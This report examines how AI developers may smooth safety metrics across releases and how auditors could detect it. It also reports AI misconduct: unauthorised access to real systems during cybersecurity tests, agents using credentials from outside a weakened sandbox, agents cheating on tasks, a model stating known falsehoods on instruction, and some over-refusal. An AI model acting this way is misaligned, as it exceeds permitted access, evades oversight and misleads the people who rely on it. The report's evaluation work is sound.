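| Harmful requests, February | Added Hindi and explosives | Yes | Recalculated | Nothing |
| Harmful requests, April | Added drugs, reorganised other categories | Yes | Recalculated | Nothing |
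| Harmful requests, September | Routine updates | Yes | Recalculated | Nothing |
| Malicious coding requests, April | Added 12 harder cases | No | Recalculated | Nothing |
| Cybench (hacking challenges), April | Corrected grading errors | Number of trials only | Recalculated | Nothing, but Anthropic doubts its value |
| AI research tasks, April | Fixed a bug in the test settings | No | Opus 4.6 rerun | Tasks with a maximum score, which no longer separated recent models |
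| Automated attacks on cyber safeguards, September | Added seven tasks, upgraded a grader | Yes | Three models rerun | Two tasks that broke in the new test environment |

The Cybench correction shows how an honest restatement can make a record smoother. Anthropic's graders had marked some successful solutions as failures, so fixing this could only raise older models' scores. Mythos Preview solved every challenge tested, and higher scores for its predecessors make its lead look smaller. Anthropic warned in the caption that the figures might not match earlier ones.

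In the coding test, Anthropic tried reminding the model to consider whether a file is malicious. It now uses the reminder only for models whose scores improve with it, and reports the better of each model's two scores. Choosing the better score mildly inflates the result if customers get the other setting, but not if the product uses the setting that produced the score. The results still weren't smooth, as the refusal rate for malicious requests rose from 83.31% for Opus 4.6 to 96.72% for Mythos Preview.

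The AI research tasks that Anthropic kept have no maximum score, and results on them have fallen as well as risen from one model to the next. In one task, the model has to make a piece of code run faster. Opus 4.5 achieved a 252-fold speedup, Opus 4.6 190-fold and Mythos Preview 399-fold. With an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. Anthropic published both Opus 4.6 figures, although reporting only the higher one could have made Mythos Preview look like no advance.

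Anthropic also corrects cards after publication and lists many of the corrections in a changelog. In the Opus 4.5 card, it replaced a chart that showed results from the wrong version of a reasoning test and corrected its account of which parts of that test it had trained on. In the Opus 4.6 card, it changed one score from 70.7% to 70.6%. The day after the Mythos Preview card came out, it removed a quotation that had actually come from Opus 4.6. A public record of even small corrections like these makes it harder to alter a major figure unnoticed.

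### Scores near the ceiling

A test is saturated when most models score close to the maximum, and its results then look smooth even if nobody has manipulated them. For example, if the odds that a model responds safely start at 9 to 1 and triple with each release, the rate of safe responses rises from 90% to about 96.4% and then to about 98.8%.

| Release | Safe responses | Change in points | Violations |
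|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90.0% | | 10.0% |
| 2 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0.8 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.3 | 0.1% |

A chart of safe response rates would level off as if progress had stopped, even though violations fall by about two thirds each time. It would also hide a deterioration, because if violations doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, the safe response rate would fall only from 99.8% to 99.6%. Anthropic described its single-request tests as nearing saturation in November 2025, and said in February that they were still useful for spotting clear regressions.

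The February card shows how a saturated test of over-refusal can miss a large difference between models. Anthropic rewrote harmless requests to include long justifications or an academic setting. In English, Sonnet 4.5 refused fewer of the ordinary requests than Opus 4.6 did (0.04% against 0.37%) but far more of the rewritten ones (8.50% against 0.04%), apparently because it treated elaborate explanations as a sign of deceit.

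An OpenAI score also stayed flat while the models' abilities differed. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires the model to pick every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

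So a dangerous capability had improved by nine points on one version of a test and not at all on another. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated at 59%. This is a confirmed case of variation that a flat published score didn't show, and it took an outside measurement to find it. It isn't evidence of deliberate smoothing, because SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, and OpenAI had stated which version it used.

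### "Comparable" in one card after another

The summaries in Anthropic's system cards vary less from card to card than the numbers do. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 generally performed similarly to previous models on harmful requests, wellbeing and bias. That month, it also called Sonnet 5 comparable to Sonnet 4.6. In July, it wrote that Opus 5 "performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8".

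The September card reports results for these models on the same version of the test. Without a system prompt, the violation rate was 2.91% for Mythos 5, 3.33% for Sonnet 5, 3.66% for Opus 5 and 5.33% for Fable 5.1. Each of the first two increases was less than half a percentage point, so "comparable" is a reasonable description of either one. But the rate for the last release, Fable 5.1, was 83% higher than the rate for the first, Mythos 5.

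The pattern is different with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer site. The violation rate rose from 0.46% for Fable 5 to 0.80% for Sonnet 5 and 1.46% for Opus 5, then fell to 0.47% for Fable 5.1. Opus 5's rate was about three times that of Fable 5, released a month earlier.

The summaries can still be accurate. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, the previous model in the same product line, and the summaries cover several kinds of test. The series also mixes different products, since Sonnet models are meant to be smaller than Opus models. When the larger drop came in September, Anthropic called the results "mixed" in the summary. But a reader who sees only the word "comparable" in successive cards may assume nothing has changed since the first.

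Some readers pay less attention to results that stay the same from one card to the next. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, began a commentary on the Mythos 5.2 card by promising to focus on what was new, and moved the model welfare findings to the end partly because they contained few surprises.

### Bad results that developers disclosed

In the September card, Anthropic disclosed several regressions beyond the score for single harmful requests. In long conversations, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. It was also more willing than recent models to follow system prompt instructions to state things it knew were false when the harm seemed low. In the June card, Anthropic disclosed regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it says it largely dealt with by changing the consumer system prompt. Google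 disclosed safety regressions for Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025.

Scores on a bias test that Anthropic runs for all its recent models also moved in both directions. The correct answer to each question is stated in the text but may conflict with a stereotype. Opus 4.1 answered 90.7% correctly, Opus 4.5 88.7%, Opus 4.6 90.9% and Mythos Preview 84.6%. Anthropic could have stopped reporting this public test after a bad result.

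In the September card, Anthropic explained that it had raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it more uncertain. It believed its arguments probably still supported "very low", so it could easily have left the rating alone. In April, though, the rating had stayed at "very low" when the risk rose with Mythos Preview, so it did not reflect that increase.

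Anthropic had to correct its account of those incidents. On July 30, it disclosed three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that should have been offline. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports four. The first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that also had internet access. Anthropic found these while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

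The Next Web's headline on Anthropic's August risk report was about another embarrassing lapse, in which the company ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off.

These disclosures are good evidence that Anthropic publishes unflattering results, but they can't show that it publishes all of them. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident because an outside evaluator was about to receive the transcripts, and nobody outside the company can tell what it would have found otherwise. The disclosures do count against the idea that Anthropic routinely smooths its most prominent metrics.

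A recent test of AI agents shows both a large change between models and a very small one. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), when something outside it would help them finish. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

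An evaluator who saw only the last two figures would not know how recently the behaviour had been common. The figures are probably close for an innocent reason, since a fix that worked for one model could well have worked for the next. Even so, O’Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models still reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, though they go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on whether evaluators count every reach outside or only misuse. It also depends heavily on the safeguards used, since simple measures cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%, enough to turn a rate of 30% into about 1%.

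### An outside record of cheating

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs the same private tests on models from many developers. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. East Money's December 2026 report gives a cheating rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September. In November, Gray Swan reported rates of 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were much closer together, at 0.8% and 1.1%.

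The Gemini figures differ by a factor of almost eight within about two months. This isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, because Flash is a faster and cheaper line and part of the difference may come from the type of model. Still, the figures show that one developer's releases can behave very differently on the same test, and smoothing could hide that variation.

Checking whether Google's own record hides this change would require Google's scores for the same behaviour in the same models. If those scores stayed around 10% while Gray Swan's went from 62.8% to 8.0%, the next step would be to compare the test settings. Without Google's scores, the tracker is evidence about the models, not about Google's reporting.

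Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them, and says it publishes every result. These rules prevent a developer from picking its best run, although Gray Swan still chooses what to test. It also isn't entirely separate from the companies it measures, since it attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards for Anthropic's September card.

### What the cards leave out

Reed and colleagues also checked how fully developers describe their tests. They used STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, to assess three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, one or more reports met the criterion partly or fully for at least one test, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven.

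Descriptions of individual tests scored worse. The best-described test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude 4, and 5 of 19 for Gemini. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite.

The gaps common to all three reports are particularly relevant to smoothing. None of the reports fully described how testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, so readers can't tell whether a developer tried equally hard with each release. They also didn't state specific results that would have proved their conclusions wrong, so a developer can decide afterwards whether a surprising score matters.

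The comparison has limits. McCaslin helped write the standard. It came out after the three reports, so the developers could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues deliberately chose some of the most detailed reports available, so the average report was probably worse. They also looked only at chemical and biological tests.

Newer evidence, including the *Evaluation Cards* study, suggests the problem remains. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones. But cheema found gaps in Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 card, so a longer card isn't necessarily complete.

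In its Opus 4.5 and 4.6 system cards, Anthropic explains that for many of its dangerous-capability tests, it reports the highest score achieved by any version of the model during training. This is cautious because higher scores indicate greater danger, but it also tends to reduce the variation between releases, just as reporting the best of ten runs does. To estimate the effect, a reader would need to know how many versions Anthropic tested each time and how much their scores differed.

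Missing details like these could hide smoothing, but they aren't evidence of it. A developer may leave out the number of runs because its template never had a place for it. An omission would be more suspicious if it depended on the result, for example if a developer published margins of error for steady scores and dropped them after a surprise. Anthropic's cards don't fit that pattern. They include margins of error for harmless response rates both when the rates were flat and when they fell sharply, but none for the coding test, even though its result improved by 13 points. OpenAI's and Google's cards have too few comparable scores to check for such a pattern.

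## How smoothing can be detected and made less rewarding

System cards leave out much of what a reader would need to recognise smoothing, but the published scores can still look suspicious. Too many may fall just inside a limit. They may vary less than scores from outside tests of the same models, or less than chance alone would produce. All of these patterns can have innocent causes, so evaluators can use statistical tests to decide what to investigate, but not to prove that a developer smoothed its record.

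### Scores just inside a limit

If developers choose which results to report in order to meet a threshold, too many published results will barely meet it. Suppose regulators want violation rates below 5%, and 18 published rates are between 4.5% and 5.5%. Without selection, about half should be below 5%, and 14 or more would fall below it by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

Researchers found the gap at zero in company earnings in much the same way. To do this for safety metrics, an analyst would need scores for many releases on the same test, with the same limit, reported to at least a tenth of a point. Hardly any such data exist. The analyst could combine different tests by measuring how much each score changed from the previous model's, but then a series of small, real improvements would look like manipulation.

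Bunching may come from developers repeating a test until they get a lucky result, but it may also come from legitimate retraining of models that failed at first. Testing the models on new prompts of the same kind can help separate the two explanations, since most should pass again if retraining fixed them and many should fail if they passed by luck.

A single result just inside a limit can mislead readers, even though it is not evidence of bunching. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one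 leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but it took an outsider with access to the private figures to show how close the result was to two.

### Comparing published scores with reruns

Independent reruns give more direct evidence, because they measure the behaviour that the published record describes. In the imaginary smoothed record of six releases in the first table, the true violation rates have a standard deviation of 0.88 points and the published rates 0.08, so the variance of the true rates is 115 times that of the published ones. If both sets of scores were equally noisy measurements of the same behaviour, a variance ratio above 11 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

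The tester has to allow for different amounts of noise before comparing the variance of the two sets of scores. Suppose all six models really have a violation rate of 2%. An outsider who gives each model 1,000 prompts will get scores with a standard deviation of about 0.44 points. A developer that averages ten such runs, with fresh prompts each time, will get a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. The outsider's variance is then ten times the developer's, only because the developer used ten times as many prompts.

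Differences in computing equipment can also add to the spread. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that configuration alone can change coding scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models on a leaderboard. A tester should therefore run all releases, including old ones, in the same environment.

That requires access to the versions of the old models that the developer tested, along with the prompts, the grader and the settings. Developers retire old models, and outsiders can often use the current ones only through products with extra safeguards. An evaluator who wants to compare six releases therefore needs to secure access before the first one is retired.

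### Too little scatter

A test for too little scatter needs only the published scores and the number of prompts behind them. For each change in a score, the analyst divides the change *d* by its expected standard error, squares the result and adds up the squares:

*X*² = Σ(*dᵢ*/SE*ᵢ*)²

If only chance moves the scores, each square averages 1, so the squares of twelve independent changes should add up to about 12.

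Suppose a developer reports violation rates of about 2% for two releases on each of twelve tests, using 1,000 fresh prompts per test for each release. The standard error is 0.44 points for each score and 0.63 points for each change between releases. Chance alone would produce changes averaging 0.50 points in size, but every reported change is only 0.31 points, or half a standard error. Squaring each change, measured in standard errors, gives 0.25, and the twelve squares add up to 3.

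For twelve changes, the chance of a total of *x* or less is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*x*/2) × Σ (*x*/2)^*k*/*k*!, with *k* running from 0 to 5

With *x* = 3, the sum is 4.4617 and e^(−1.5) is 0.2231, which gives a chance of 0.45%.

| Total of the twelve squares | Chance of a total this low or lower |
|---:|---:|
| 12 | 55% |
| 6 | 8.4% |
| 4 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.45% |
| 2 | 0.06% |

Real changes in behaviour make a low total even less likely. If every true rate had moved by one standard error, the expected total would be 24 instead of 12. A total of 3 therefore means that the two releases scored more alike than two tests of the *same* model normally would.

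In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that the results of Gregor Mendel's pea-breeding experiments fitted the theory implausibly well. He suspected an assistant who knew which results Mendel expected. An engineer who reruns only the surprising tests could likewise make a safety record fit expectations too closely.

### Honest records that look too smooth

The 0.45% depends on the standard errors being right, and they will be too large if both releases answered the same prompts. Two models that fail on many of the same prompts share much of the random error in their results. If their results have a correlation of 0.75, the variance of the change is only a quarter of what the formula for separate prompts gives. An honest developer's total would then average 3, and a total of 3 or less would be more likely than not. This is a good reason for developers to publish the correlation, as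 Miller recommends, because without it an outsider could easily accuse a developer of smoothing when it had only used the better method of testing both releases on the same prompts.

The tests may also share prompts with each other. If the twelve tests form three groups of four whose results always move together, the chance of a total of 3 or less rises to about 14%.

Saturation causes a different problem. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, most tests of 1,000 prompts will record no failures. Across twelve such tests, there is about a 10% chance that every score stays the same between two releases. The changes then add up to zero, which would look impossible to someone who applied the formula with a standard error from a less saturated test.

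The conclusion is even weaker when there are few releases. If three changes are each half a standard error, their squares add up to 0.75, and chance alone produces a total that low about 14% of the time. To match the 0.45% probability for twelve changes, the three would have to average about 15% of a standard error.

A long series of releases on one test also needs a slightly different calculation. Thirteen releases give twelve successive changes, but these are not independent, because a lucky score for one release makes the change before it look better and the change after it look worse. The analyst can instead subtract the average of all thirteen scores from each score and divide the result by the standard error of a single score. If the true rate never moved, the squares of these thirteen values again add up to about 12.

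Somebody who checks enough honest records will find one that looks smooth by chance. Among 100 honest records, there is about a 36% chance that at least one has a total of 3 or less. The sensible response to a low total is to ask the developer how many runs it made and whether the releases shared prompts. A developer that kept its logs can answer both questions quickly.

### What each remedy would block

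Evaluators can also change the rules to reduce smoothing. The main proposals address different choices developers make, so a developer subject to only one proposal can usually smooth its record in another way.

| Remedy | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed panel of tests for every release | Dropping or replacing a test after a surprising result | Training close to the panel, choosing among runs |
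| Results from every run and candidate | Reporting the run or version closest to the last score | Training until the score returns to normal, trials outside the log |
| Plans registered before testing | Choosing settings, exclusions or the comparison model afterwards | Private trials before registration |
| A public log of restatements | Changing an old score or grader quietly | Anything decided before the first publication |
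| Random review | Escaping scrutiny by looking ordinary | Smoothing that leaves no trace in the records |
| Independent reruns | Reporting a lucky run or an undisclosed setting | Models that recognise tests, versions never released |

A fixed panel of prompts makes it easy to follow one behaviour over time, but the longer it stays in use, the more likely its prompts are to leak into training data. Developers can keep the prompts private and add new ones for each release. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the fixed prompts but 3% of the new ones, with 1,000 of each. The 2-point gap is more than three standard errors, so if the new prompts are no harder, likely explanations are that the fixed prompts leaked or that the model was trained on similar ones. When a fixed test becomes too easy and needs replacing, the maintainer can run both the old and new versions on at least one release so that readers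 can connect the two series of results.

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, supports several of these measures. Its publisher is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guide tells evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models or versions. It allows more variation in prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may bring out much less of another's ability. This flexibility makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but it also lets a developer choose the setting that makes a new model look like the old one.

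The guide also excludes tests of refusals and other safeguards, and tests of what a model tends to do, so it doesn't cover most of the safety metrics that a developer might want to smooth. Evaluators could apply much of its advice to those metrics, but they aren't required to.

### Recording the runs and plans

If developers published every run, they would gain nothing by choosing the most convenient one. They could start by reporting the runs they already make, which requires little more than a log. Additional runs are expensive, since testing a model ten times costs roughly ten times as much as testing it once. The International Network's guide advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of tests count as good practice.

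More results also mean more false alarms. Anthropic's test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas. If a reviewer investigates every area whose change falls outside a 95% margin, an unchanged model has about a 56% chance of triggering at least one investigation, assuming the areas are independent. Using a 99.7% margin for each area lowers this to about 5%, but the reviewer will miss more small but real changes. The reviewer should choose the margin before seeing the results, for the same reason that the developer should choose its settings in advance.

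A log of test runs won't reveal much if the developer selected the model before those runs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the common practice of giving outsiders only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, proposes assessing whole training runs instead, so that assessors could examine intermediate versions, training data, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo designed this approach to catch scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer, but it would also show whether a developer had kept training until a score resembled previous ones.

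Developers can hide a model version by releasing it late or not at all. A fixed assessment date makes this harder. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during one four-week window. A developer could still plan its training around a date it knew in advance, so unannounced dates would work better.

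Registration means recording the tests, settings, number of runs and rules for excluding results before testing starts. The developer can keep the prompts private and publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the plan, which lets anyone who later receives the plan check that nobody has altered it. Testers will still need to fix bugs and adjust prompts, and the International Network's guide allows this if they document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. A developer can defeat the purpose of registration by making private trial runs beforehand, so an auditor would need to compare the plan's date with the computer logs.

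The EU's Code of Practice already calls for repeated runs and adequate statistical power, as part of a requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible. This should reduce surprises due to chance and make real changes easier to see. But the Code doesn't require developers to publish every run, and the fullest account goes to the AI Office rather than the public.

Other reporting standards remain voluntary. In November, Anthropic published recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety evaluations, and acknowledged that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes general disclosure principles for developers, government agencies and independent researchers, whose current practices differ. Common principles would make records easier to compare, but a developer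 can follow a reporting template and still leave out a run that nobody else knows about.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access to a developer's systems and records as an employee, could find such a run. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. METR's six-person team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction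 is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms are clearly better than those for the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic could have blocked. They seem well suited to finding smoothing, because the number of times a developer ran a test doesn't obviously fall into any of the example categories. So far, though, METR has used its greater access to assess how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. To look for smoothing, METR would need a separate project comparing the scores in a system card with all the runs behind them.

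OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

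That restriction matters for smoothing because a log may record that somebody discarded a run but not why. An employee could explain that the grader crashed, or that a manager disliked the result. If OpenAI declined to confirm the second explanation and no document supported it, readers would learn only that Apollo had been unable to publish something.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review that comes closest to checking a safety record. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine selected internal alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the work, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff.

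Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI withheld a version with an unusual score, Transluce might discover this but be unable to tell the public. The unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company would at least know.

In its OpenAI pilot, METR has more freedom to choose what to examine within the company's largest reinforcement learning run. It will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. This search could reveal differences between versions that a final score hides, but not differences between that run and earlier ones.

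Critics say these pilots fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on an approved list. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

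AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a higher standard. It calls for evaluators to have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees and direct, candid conversations with staff. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time, to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request much broader redactions, covering intellectual property and "other non-public information".

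The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that evaluators can rely on after an unflattering report. Retaliation is a concern even when the company doesn't pay the evaluator. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI could respond to harsh findings by offering less access. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may hesitate to accuse a company of smoothing based on a statistical pattern.

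### Checking conclusions when the evidence is secret

Confidentiality is a strong objection to publishing everything that an embedded evaluator sees. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted version of METR's report on AI research at the company. White wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Embedding evaluators therefore still requires the public's trust, but places some of it in the evaluator instead of the developer.

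The agreements partly deal with this by letting evaluators describe the effect of redactions. In its November review, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers can then at least give less weight to an important conclusion that rests on evidence they can't see.

Evidence of smoothing should need less secrecy than evidence about research methods. An evaluator could report that a developer ran a test 14 times, published the ninth result and used a different grader from the previous release, without revealing a prompt or how the model works. Developers might object that the number of runs reveals something about their computing budget, but they could let the evaluator publish a range instead.

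EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An embedded evaluator can find a discarded run but may not be able to publish the details. An independent tester, who can't see that run, would complement the evaluator by being able to publish everything about a new test.

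Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims and publish the results. Claims about smoothing would have to be specific enough to check. A developer might claim that the violation rate on a named test had risen by no more than half a percentage point since the last release, and that it had reported every valid run. An evaluator could check both parts, whereas a claim that two models are "broadly comparable" is almost impossible to falsify. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.

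### Making it cheaper to report a surprise

Better records won't remove the incentive to smooth metrics if evaluators still examine only the developers with surprising results, so some reviews should be random. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining periodic reviews, reviews after major changes or incidents, and continuous automated monitoring. Periodic and continuous checks also cover developers with steady results, but a developer can prepare for a periodic review if it knows the date. Random reviews would fit easily into this system.

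Suppose a surprising result leads to a review that costs the developer $1 million, and the developer can avoid the review by smoothing. Reviewers pick 10% of ordinary-looking releases at random and detect smoothing in half the cases where it is present. Smoothing then has a 5% chance of discovery, so it pays unless discovery would cost the developer more than $20 million. If better access raises the detection rate to 90%, that threshold falls to about $11 million. The cost of discovery could include a fine, lost customers, a delayed release or a new review of every earlier model.

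Evaluators can also make honest reporting cheaper. If a developer that explains a surprising result and hands over its logs faces a review costing only $200,000, being caught smoothing would have to cost it more than $4 million to deter it, even at the original detection rate. A cheaper review may be easier to arrange than a very large penalty because it saves both sides money.

Random reviews would also help to estimate how common smoothing is, which nobody can do from suspicious cases alone. If reviewers who could recognise smoothing found none in 30 randomly chosen releases, the true share of smoothed records could still be about 10%, but probably not much higher. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out materially significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

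Their other recommendations would limit a developer's choices before a review begins. Auditors would define their own metrics and criteria instead of just checking the ones a company chose, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Audit findings would expire when important assumptions no longer held, so a developer couldn't rely on an old assessment after changing the model or its safeguards.

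A public log of restatements carries the most obvious risk of penalizing honest developers. A developer that lists 30 corrections can look careless beside one that lists none, even if the second made the same mistakes without disclosing them. Newspapers and competitors will make that comparison whatever evaluators do, but a review board can avoid making it by treating disclosed corrections as routine and penalizing only changes it discovers itself.

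The board shouldn't extend this leniency to the behaviour that a surprising result reveals. If a violation rate rises from 1% to 6% and the limit is 5%, the model fails, however openly the developer reported the increase. But if the rate rises from 1% to 3% and the developer explains why, the verdict should be no worse than if the rate had been 3% all along. If the rate later falls back to 1%, the board should accept that too, after checking that the developer ran the same test.
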